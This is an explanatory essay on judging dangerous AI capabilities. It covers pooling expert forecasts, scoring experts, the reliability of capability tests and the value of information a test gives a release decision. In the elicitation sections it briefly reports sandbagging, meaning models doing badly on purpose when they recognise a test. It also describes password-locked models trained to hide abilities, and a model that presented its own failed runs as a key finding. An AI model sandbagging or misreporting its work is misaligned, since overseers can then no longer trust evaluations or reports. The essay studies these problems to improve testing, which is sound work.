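Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in green technology. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy, weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate, so an overall record would not have shown the difference that matters for a panel on AI. The median of the pooled forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than a simple formula that assumed current trends would continue.

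Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have gone out of date even faster. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, so one or two lucky solutions can decide the answer to a seed question based on such a small benchmark.

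In the spring of 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

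In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

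Todd, who writes about AI and took part in the panel, was more optimistic than most but still underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September. He attributes his errors partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and says he had corrected this by the end of 2025.

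A forecaster's old track record is less useful if they have since learned from their mistakes. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. An organiser who used the 2022 tournament to set weights would penalise some of them for views they no longer hold.

### From progress to a single model

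An expert's skill at forecasting progress may be a poor guide to how well they can answer question 1. Benchmark forecasts depend on how quickly the whole field improves, whereas question 1 depends on what one finished model can do for a water company's software developer, and therefore on where such people get stuck. In the malware workshop, the experts knew which exercises the model could solve and still disagreed about how much it would help a criminal gang. Someone with years of experience breaking into networks could be an excellent judge of how much a model would help, even if they were poor at predicting benchmark trends.

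None of the studies above tests whether the skill carries over. The closest evidence, from the 2022 tournament, is discouraging, because people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks. Unpublished results about earlier models and real users therefore make better seed questions than forecasts of AI progress, though forecasts are easier to collect.

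Weighting also can't correct an error that the whole panel shares, because a weighted mean always lies between the lowest answer and the highest. If the experts on question 1 are all too slow to recognise new capabilities, the right probability could be higher than any weighting would give. The organiser can at least calculate how large the error would have to be for the probability to reach the threshold of 0.10. The true odds would have to be 26% higher than the pooled odds if the organiser used the geometric mean, and about twice as high with the median. But the record on benchmarks doesn't justify raising the probability of every dangerous capability. In the laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect, even though models had already done well on written biology tasks.

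### Scoring experts without known answers

When there are no good seed questions, the organiser can compare the experts with each other. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for questions that may take decades to settle. The organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other team's median answer. The organiser can score the predictions as soon as both teams have finished, even if the correct answer is never known.

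The idea is that people who can't communicate with the other team will best predict its answer by working out the true answer and trusting the other team to do the same. This assumes that the other team is skilled and makes an effort, that nobody has arranged an answer in advance, and that people don't all settle on an obvious guess. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They also suggest asking for an ordinary forecast alongside each prediction of the other team, so that organisers can compare the two kinds of score when the truth does emerge.

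The method suits Ben better than Ada. If Ada has noticed something about the model that nobody else has, she should still expect the other team's median to be near 0.05, and she will score best by saying so. An organiser who used these scores as weights would favour whoever knew the prevailing opinion. To find out what Ada thinks, the organiser has to ask for her own probability separately.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is designed to avoid this problem. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a large group say that the model has the capability, but the group's average prediction was 15%. Their answer earns log₂(0.30/0.15), or 1 point. The majority's answer, at 70% instead of the predicted 85%, earns −0.28. People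 get further points for predicting the shares accurately.

This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Experts who believe the model has the capability will predict that a larger share of the group agrees with them than the other experts will, so the average prediction of that share is too low. The mathematics assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and updated them rationally on their own evidence, but in a panel of five, one person's answer moves the share by 20 percentage points. If several experts have picked up the same false rumour without realising how far it has spread, their answer will be surprisingly common and will score well. The part of the score that rewards predicting others' answers also favours people who know the prevailing view.

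Coherence checks test only whether an expert's answers are consistent with each other. The probability that the insider reaches the control server can't be higher than the probability that they get past the first machine, and the conditional forecasts in the previous section have to add up. Weighting experts by coherence assumes that consistent experts are also accurate, but Ada and Ben both gave coherent answers about the network test, and their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. An expert who copies a consistent set of published estimates will pass every check without adding any information, while someone working through a new line of thought may give inconsistent answers. It is therefore better to go back to an expert about an incoherent answer than to reduce their weight.

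Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In its first survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the mistake. If an organiser asks Ben what Ada's team will say, his answer should not be averaged in as his own probability.

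### Reporting more than one number

Before seeing the answers, the organiser should choose one rule for the main result, so that nobody can pick the rule that gives the decision they want. An equally weighted mean is a sensible choice when missing the capability would be very costly, because it gives most influence to a lone warning. The report to the decision-maker should then include the results under other reasonable rules and flag any that would change the decision:

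| Rule | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted mean | 0.132 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.081 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Performance-weighted mean | 0.08 | 0.10 | Between 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Does the decision flip? | Yes | No | No |

The organiser doesn't need seed questions to fill in the last two columns. Every answer to question 2 is exactly at the threshold, where the two sets of safeguards have equal expected losses. Every answer to question 3 is far above it, so any weights would lead to strict safeguards. Only question 1 justifies the work of scoring the experts. For that question, the decision-maker should also see the five original answers and be told that the result depends on whether Ada gets more or less than about a tenth of the weight.

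## How far a capability test can be trusted

A test on question 1 could help show whether Ada deserved more than a tenth of the weight, but tests can also be wrong, and often nobody can tell when they are. A hospital can compare a new scan with what surgeons later find, but the equivalent for a dangerous AI capability would be to let someone carry out the attack. Testers therefore have no stable ground truth, meaning a correct answer to check results against that stays correct as the model and its tools change.

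### Two models with the same benchmark score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on this index. Epoch also gave these two models and four others tasks from its staff's work, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. Astra averaged 65%, and Fable scored 17 points more.

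The percentages are shares of a rubric, which lists what good work must contain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why 65% still counts as a failure. In the October round, the earlier GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limits so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who only checked that the report contained a clear finding would have missed the mistake.

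Whether a model passed also depended on the standard Epoch chose. Two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would, so they would have passed that task if Epoch had required contractor-level work.

Fable is not clearly better at office work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks. OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), also put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. Fable's score on that test excludes nine of the 122 tasks because a fallback model took part in them.

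Epoch's sample was also small, with 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Even *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 office tasks, could not separate its leading models with statistical confidence. Epoch's study is good evidence about work at Epoch, and it shows how much models that tie on an index can still differ. The index can also be split by subject. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A developer worried about attacks on software should start with the software engineering scores.

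### How a capable model can fail

Capability elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as better prompts, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, and software that guides the model through a long task. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training the model with five to 20 times the computing power would have. A tester who skips them may therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do.

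A recent robotics experiment shows how much control software can affect a test result. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes how the company Robocurve had Astra use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original software. It succeeded in all ten with software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The model and the number of calls allowed to it were the same in both cases. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. If the software had made no difference, a gap of five successes would still appear about 3% of the time.

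A model's effort setting can change its test result. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis at maximum effort, but loses that lead one setting lower. Safety filters can also lower scores, and Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that they did so for some models on the cybersecurity and biology parts of GDPx. Treating a filtered score as the model's full capability would be a serious error on question 1, which asks about the model without its safeguards.

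A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, perhaps by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The new model's scores also fell slightly on some biology tests. Zvi worries that this was sandbagging, but such a small drop could equally be noise, and the scores alone can't show which it was.

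Sometimes a test result is misleading because the test is faulty. A capable model will fail a task that has no valid solution, and a weak model may pass if the scoring accepts a wrong answer. SemiAnalysis, the research company behind GDPx, ran its quality checks on another popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half of the tasks as broken. In its October audit, Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge another four.

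### How a high score can mislead

A model can score well because it saw the answers in training. According to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Artificial Analysis responded to this risk in September 2026 by raising the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45%. It also dropped a saturated science test and added new ones. Over three versions of the index, published within about a week and differing only in their choice of tests, Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to two and then to zero.

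OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has also saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with a score of 99.9%. Tests that are too hard hide differences at the bottom of the scale instead. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal parts of GDPx, so those parts can't show which of those models is closest to succeeding.

The tasks may also represent the real activity poorly. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that weak links between tasks and the ability they are meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misguided policy. Coefficient Giving wants high scores to go with strong real-world performance and low scores with weak performance.

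In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, experienced professionals compared the work of models and people without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed, and appeared to do less well in jobs that depend on working out what a client really wants. Mercor (2026), the company behind APEX-Agents, tried to address this in a revised version by moving some of the necessary information into places such as simulated emails, where the model has to find it.

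Finally, graders disagree. SemiAnalysis reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a set of carefully checked tasks, apparently from GDPval. Language models are cheaper graders, but the models in Epoch's November study preferred their own output to better human work. Mercor found that its automatic grader needed changes to deal with "scattergunning", in which a model gives many answers to raise the chance that one is right. An organiser can limit these problems by writing the rubric before seeing any results, having two people grade each piece separately, and hiding which model or person produced it.

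### What success and failure each show

Success on a realistic task is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one. A model that gets through a realistic replica of a company's network has shown it can do so, provided it didn't cheat or find the solution online. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong tools.

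The blog Planned Obsolescence seems to argue the opposite about tests for biological weapons: a model that fails is probably safe, while one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. But the tests it discusses are much easier than making a weapon. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through months of laboratory work, and one that can answer them may still be unable to give that guidance.

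Sensitivity and specificity describe both cases. If *p* is the probability before the test, the probabilities after it are:

- after success: *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]
- after failure: *p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

The table applies these formulas to question 1, starting from the experts' mean of 0.132. The error rates in the first and last rows are invented.

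| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question set | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| The running example's test | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Hard, realistic task | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Success on the hard task multiplies by six the probability that the model has the capability, while failure only about halves it. Success on the easy questions barely changes that probability, and failure is reassuring only if the test's sensitivity really is 0.95. The sensitivity would be lower if a safety filter blocked half of the questions.

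### Can a test show that a model is unable?

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. Someone may later find a better prompt, add a tool or train the model further, and the model may also learn a missing skill from information it reads during a task. In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in the original benchmark. With new supporting software from a Google project, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

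One reply is to document how hard the testers tried. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher who tested AI on his own job states that he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and could have done much more, so readers can judge his results accordingly. In its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks testers for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of methods that didn't help. If the last week of work didn't raise the score, a failed test is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, though the testers may have run out of ideas. Coefficient Giving still lists how to measure this human effort as an open question.

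Testers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. This can bring out an ability that prompting does not reveal, and it makes sandbagging harder. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work for skills people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known kinds of flaw. But testers have no examples to train the model on for an attack nobody has thought of.

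Another reply is to leave a safety margin by taking precautions when the model reaches some level below the dangerous one. The institute's figure of five to 20 times the computing power gives a rough idea of how much ability a later improvement in elicitation might add. Barnett and Thiergart object that a single advance could produce both the milder ability that should serve as a warning and the dangerous one, leaving no time to act.

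No test shows the limit of what a model could ever do, but many decisions don't require knowing that limit. A well-documented failure shows that people with certain skills, tools and time didn't get the model to do something. For question 1, this is close to what the developer needs to know, because the question specifies a software developer, a standard coding tool and five working days. It is less useful when the concern is a government that may be better at elicitation than the testers, or a model acting on its own.

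### Estimating the error rates

The organiser should ask the experts for sensitivity and specificity before the test, while nobody has a result to defend. For sensitivity, the question might be: "Imagine 100 models that have this capability. How many would the test detect?" This is easier to answer in parts. An expert might give these probabilities for a capable model, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

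- the prompts and tools bring out the ability: 0.90
- the tasks need the same skills as the real attack: 0.95
- the model doesn't hold back: 0.97
- the graders recognise the success: 0.96

Their product is about 0.80, the sensitivity in the running example. Better prompts and tools could raise sensitivity by up to nine percentage points, and better grading by only about three.

Experts' conditional forecasts imply error rates for the test. In the earlier notation, sensitivity is P(C) × P(U if C) / P(U). For the test on the replica network, Ada's forecasts imply a sensitivity of almost 1 and a specificity of 0.08, while Ben's imply 0.53 and 0.97. Ada expects nearly every model like this one to get through the replica, including those that would not help an insider. Ben expects few to get through and thinks the test would miss almost half of the models that would help. Averaging their figures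 would hide this disagreement, so the organiser should look for evidence about the test itself.

The best evidence of a capability test's accuracy comes from running it on models whose ability other people have already established. Suppose eight models are known to have the capability and the test detects seven. With so few models, it is safer to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a sensitivity of (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.80. If the test raises no false alarm on eight models known to lack the capability, the same rule gives a specificity of 0.90 rather than 1.00. Models from one family tend to succeed and fail together, so eight of them may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The known models may also be far above or below the dangerous level, which makes them easier to classify than a new model near that level.

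When a capability is new, there may be no model known to have it. The organiser can then have a human specialist attempt the task with the same tools and scoring. If the specialist fails, the test may be impossible. Researchers can also train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether testers without the password can find the ability. Coefficient Giving cites work on such models in asking whether fine-tuning reliably overcomes weak elicitation and sandbagging.

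Some parts of a test are easier to check than the whole. Mercor labelled 1,407 rubric items by hand, from 337 attempts at its tasks, to improve its automatic grader. Checking the grader this way can show how often it misjudges a piece of work, but not how often a model that does well on the tasks would do well in a real office. The organiser still depends on the experts' estimates for that, and little published evidence shows how good such estimates are for AI tests.

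Rough figures can still be enough. With a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity below about 0.34, the probability for question 1 would stay above the action threshold of 0.10 even if the model failed the test. The developer would then choose strict safeguards whatever the result. So the experts don't need to agree on whether the sensitivity is 0.7 or 0.8, as long as they agree that it is well above a third.

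### How long a result lasts

Test results go out of date quickly. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help in March 2026, and 46% in October. In Epoch's October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. About three weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same, a buyer who relied on the October tie would have been wrong about the newest versions.

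A finding that a model lacks a capability goes out of date faster than a finding that it has one, because new tools and small updates usually add abilities, even when the model's name stays the same. The organiser can allow for this by asking the experts how likely a model without the capability is to gain it in a given month. In the running example, the probability for question 1 is 0.033 after the model fails the test. If the monthly chance is 1%, the probability rises back to the threshold of 0.10 after about seven months; at 3%, this takes a little over two. The developer should record with the result the date when the probability is due to reach the threshold, and repeat the test before then if the model gets a major update or someone publishes a much better way to use it.

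### Checking the experts and checking the test

The organiser may have no known answers against which to check the experts, the test, or both, and the two problems need different remedies. If nobody knows whether Ada or Ben is right about question 1, the organiser can still score them on seed questions about earlier models. Those scores don't show whether the replica network is a good test. To find that out, the organiser needs models of known ability, or a different kind of test that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

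Confusing a test result with the capability being tested can reward the wrong expert. Suppose the model fails the network test because its tools kept crashing. Ben expected a failure and Ada didn't, so Ben was right about the result, but the crashes leave open which of them was right about the capability. The organiser can score both of them on P(C), their forecast of the result, but should leave P(U), their view of the capability, unscored until better evidence arrives. Otherwise, an expert who is good at predicting a faulty test will carry more weight on every later panel.

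Agreement between the experts and a follow-up test may be weak evidence that they are right. If the experts based their views on benchmark scores and the test is a similar benchmark, both could share the same error.

### What each kind of test can establish

| Type of test | Cost and speed | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Cheapest; hours or days | The model knows the material | The model may lack knowledge that harder steps require |
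| Automated agent tasks | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per run; days | The model can finish self-contained tasks | Little, unless testers tried several set-ups |
| Expert red-teaming | Scarce specialists; days or weeks | At least one dangerous use is possible | These specialists found none in the time they had |
| Controlled uplift trial | Possibly millions of dollars; weeks or months | The model helps people like the participants | Any help was probably too small for the trial to detect |
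| Long real-world task | Thousands of dollars or more, plus expert grading; days or weeks | The model can do that whole job | Little about other jobs or better set-ups |

The earlier figure of $40,000 for testing nine models on nine automated benchmarks is about $500 per model per benchmark. Automated tasks can be substantial; those in APEX-Agents would each take a professional one or two hours. In expert red-teaming, specialists look for ways to make the model do something dangerous. Unlike a fixed set of tasks, this lets them follow up surprising answers, but the result depends heavily on who the specialists are.

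An uplift trial includes human users, so it can capture difficulties they face that other tests often leave out. Planned Obsolescence describes a hypothetical, demanding version in which novices try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000 and perhaps three months. With 100 participants, the trial would cost $5 million before prizes, staff and supervision.

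Long tasks needn't be very expensive to test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had agents try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best result achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The study compared the agents with only one human invention, so the agents might do better or worse on another problem.

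The best type of test for question 1 depends on what the developer would do without one. At the experts' mean of 0.132, it would already choose strict safeguards, so only a failure by the model could change its decision. The test should therefore be highly sensitive, with thorough elicitation and several different approaches. If the developer used the median of 0.05, it would start from ordinary safeguards, and only a success by the model could change its decision. A week with two good network specialists might then be enough, since a single attack that works on a realistic replica would be hard to dismiss.

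## Calculating what a test is worth to the decision

A test's value to the developer depends on how likely it is to change the choice of safeguards and how much loss that change would avoid. Statisticians worked out how to calculate this value more than 60 years ago, and the calculation takes a few lines when the choice is between two sets of safeguards.

### Perfect information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, start from opportunity loss, or regret. This is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have been, given the truth. In the running example, the regrets are:

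| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 90 | 0 |
| Strict safeguards | 0 | 10 |

The regret of 90 is the loss of 100 minus the 10 that would have been lost with strict safeguards anyway. At the experts' mean probability of 0.132, the expected regret is 0.132 × 90 = 11.88 with ordinary safeguards and 0.868 × 10 = 8.68 with strict ones. The developer should therefore choose strict safeguards, which leaves an expected regret of 8.68. Learning the truth before deciding would remove that regret, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 8.68.

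The same figure comes from comparing losses directly:

EVPI = min over *a* of E[L(*a*, *s*)] − E[min over *a* of L(*a*, *s*)]

Here L(*a*, *s*) is the loss from action *a* when the truth is *s*, and E is the probability-weighted average over the possible truths. The first term is the expected loss if the developer must choose one action before learning the truth, and the second is the expected loss if it can learn the truth first and then choose the best action. For question 1, this gives 10 − (0.132 × 10 + 0.868 × 0) = 8.68.

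In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, illustrated the idea with a construction company bidding for a government contract. He asked how much the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid, leaving aside legal and moral concerns. The company could then bid just below its rival, or stay out if the price would not cover its costs. The spy's report is worth the extra profit the company makes by using it.

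The EVPI is a useful ceiling on what any test is worth, even though the developer can't get perfect information about whether its model has the capability. It depends only on the probabilities and the losses, so the organiser can calculate it before anyone has designed a test. A trial of question 1 that costs 10 would be above the ceiling, so the organiser can turn it down without discussing its error rates.

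A developer has to measure what it gives up to run a test in the same unit as the losses, which needn't be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director might count patients cured, and subtract any cures lost because patients took part in a trial. To allow for side effects, the director could ask how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to justify adopting it. Similarly, a developer could ask how many weeks of delay it would accept to avoid each kind of loss, then count everything in weeks. The calculation also assumes that a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as a loss of 10, which isn't true if a loss of 100 would bankrupt the company.

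### A test that can be wrong

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) applies the same reasoning to a fallible test. For question 1 and a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the steps are:

1. Without the test, the developer chooses strict safeguards and loses 10.
2. The test finds the capability with probability 0.132 × 0.8 + 0.868 × 0.1 = 0.192. The probability that the model has it then rises to 0.55, and the developer keeps strict safeguards and loses 10.
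3. The test finds nothing with probability 0.808. The probability falls to 0.033, and the developer switches to ordinary safeguards, with an expected loss of 3.27.
4. The average loss with the test is 0.192 × 10 + 0.808 × 3.27 = 4.56.
5. The test is therefore worth 10 − 4.56 = 5.44.

In general, if *x* is the test's result:

EVSI = min over *a* of E[L(*a*, *s*)] − E over *x* of {min over *a* of E[L(*a*, *s*) given *x*]}

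Subtracting the test's cost of 2 leaves 3.44, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling.

The test is worth 5.44, compared with 8.68 for perfect information. Nearly three-quarters of the 3.24 shortfall comes from capabilities the test would miss, and the rest from false alarms. Raiffa and Schlaifer use this shortfall to limit the search for a better test. The developer should not pay more than 3.24 extra for one, however good it is.

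An EVSI can't be negative, because the developer is free to ignore the result. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of slides on Bayesian decision theory, presents a related theorem that waiting for evidence is strictly better if the evidence is free and might change your decision. But waiting is rarely free for a company with a finished model. If each week of delay cost 1, a four-week test of question 1 would cost 6 in total, and the developer should release the model with strict safeguards straight away.

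### Why disagreement is a poor guide

If the developer pooled the answers to question 1 with the geometric mean of odds (0.081) or the median (0.05), it would start from ordinary safeguards. The test would be worth 4.90 under the first rule and 2.65 under the second. Both values exceed the test's cost of 2, so people who disagree about the pooling rule, and therefore about the safeguards, can still agree to buy the test.

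The calculation gives very different answers for the other two questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between lowest and highest expert | 0.38 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mean probability | 0.132 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability after a negative test | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| Value of perfect information | 8.68 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| Value of the test | 5.44 | 6.30 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 3.44 | 4.30 | −2.00 |

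If there is time for only one test, the developer should choose question 2, even though the experts agree on it. All five put the probability exactly at the action threshold, so either result would determine which safeguards the developer should prefer.

Experts disagree most about question 3, but its test is worth nothing to the decision. Even after a negative result, the probability would still be 0.25, and the developer would keep strict safeguards. Knowing the truth would be worth 4, but this test isn't accurate enough to provide any of that. With the same specificity, its sensitivity would have to exceed 0.93 before a negative result could change the decision, and reach about 0.97 for the test to be worth its cost.

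With these losses and error rates, the test is worth more than 2 whenever the pooled probability is between about 0.04 and 0.26. The pooled probability can fall in that range whether the experts' answers are close together or far apart. Ranking the questions by the gap between the experts' answers would put question 3 first and question 2 last, which is the reverse of the correct order.

Disagreement can still matter for another reason: some of the people who have to act on the result may not accept it.

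### What the test is worth to each expert

To see who would act on a result, the organiser can repeat the calculation with each expert's own probability in place of the pooled one. The table does this for the original test of question 1 and for two improved versions, one with a sensitivity of 0.95 and one with a specificity of 0.98:

| Expert's probability | Original test | Higher sensitivity | Higher specificity |
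|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 1.24 |
| 0.04 (Ben) | 1.92 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 3.33 | 3.41 |
| 0.15 | 4.95 | 6.98 | 5.63 |
| 0.40 (Ada) | 0 | 3.60 | 0 |

At their own probabilities, three of the five experts would value the original test at less than 2. Ben would value it at nearly 2, because he thinks the model probably lacks the capability and doesn't expect to learn much. Ada would value it at nothing, because a negative result would lower her probability only to 0.13, and she would still want strict safeguards. At the pooled probability, the test is worth 5.44, more than it is worth to any of the experts. The developer has more to gain from evidence because it doesn't know which expert to believe, while most of the experts feel fairly sure which safeguards are right.

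If Ada and Ben both have to approve the release, a good test needs one result that would change Ada's mind and another that would change Ben's. This is easy to check with odds. The action threshold of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. Ada's odds are 2 to 3, six times as high, so a negative result has to be more than six times as likely from a model that lacks the capability as from one that has it. In the original test, it is only 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely. Ben's odds are 1 to 24, so a positive result has to be more than about 2.7 times as likely from a model that has the capability as from one that lacks it. In the original test, it is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely, so the test could change Ben's mind but not Ada's.

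The original test could therefore change Ben's decision but not Ada's. Reducing false alarms through more careful grading would make the test more valuable to Ben but still worthless to Ada. Better prompts and tools, which raise the sensitivity, would help both of them. At a specificity of 0.9, Ada would start to act on a negative result once the sensitivity passed 0.85, and the test would be worth its cost to her at about 0.91. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it would be worth more than 2 to both of them.

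This assumes that Ada and Ben accept the same error rates. They didn't for the test on the replica network, where Ada expected the model to succeed and Ben expected it to fail. But the organiser can calculate a test's value directly from their conditional forecasts. Ada thought there was a 5% chance of a failure, which would lower her probability to 0.02. With ordinary safeguards, her expected loss would then be 2 instead of 10. The test is therefore worth 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to her. The table gives the same calculation for Ben, for the specialists' review of the model's advice, and for a manager who thinks Ada and Ben are equally likely to be right:

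| | Network test | Specialists' review |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 1.6 | 0 |
| Undecided manager | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The review scored well on how much Ada expected to learn, but it is worth nothing to her decision because even a negative verdict would leave her at the action threshold. The network test is worth far more to the manager, who sees an even chance of each result, than to either adviser.

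### Deciding what to learn about whooping cranes

Conservation managers have used this method with experts' judgements in place of data. From 2001, conservationists released captive-bred whooping cranes, an endangered North American bird, to establish a new migratory population in the eastern United States. The adults survived well, but by the spring of 2009 they had laid eggs in 41 nests and raised only one chick to fledging. Most nests failed because the parents abandoned them, and nobody knew why.

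That March, Runge, Converse and Lyons ran a four-day workshop for the manager of the Wisconsin refuge where the birds nested (*Which uncertainty?*, 2011). The experts suggested 34 explanations and kept the eight they thought most credible. Each expert then divided 40 points among the eight to show how strongly they believed each one. The manager and his team drew up seven strategies. Ten experts then predicted how each strategy would perform if each explanation were true. They revised their predictions after a discussion, and again by email after the workshop.

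The experts predicted the number of pairs, the young fledged per pair, the adults' survival and the birds' condition before migration. Runge and colleagues combined these four outcomes into one score from 0 to 1, with about 60% of the weight on young fledged. Restoring the refuge's meadows, which would give the birds more food, had the highest average score across the eight explanations, at 0.590. If the manager could learn the true explanation before choosing a strategy, the expected score would rise to 0.707, so perfect information was worth 0.117, an improvement of about 20%.

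Runge and colleagues then calculated how much of this gain would come from testing each explanation separately:

| Explanation | Experts' weight | Best strategy if true, and its score | Score for restoring meadows | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive parents off the nest | 29.1% | Stop removing eggs: 0.589 | 0.373 | 54% |
| The refuge has too little food | 22.8% | Restore meadows: 0.992 | 0.992 | Under 1% |
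| Birds reared by people in costumes make poor parents | 11.9% | Keep people away: 0.485 | 0.429 | 6% |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap eggs: 0.740 | 0.363 | 32% |
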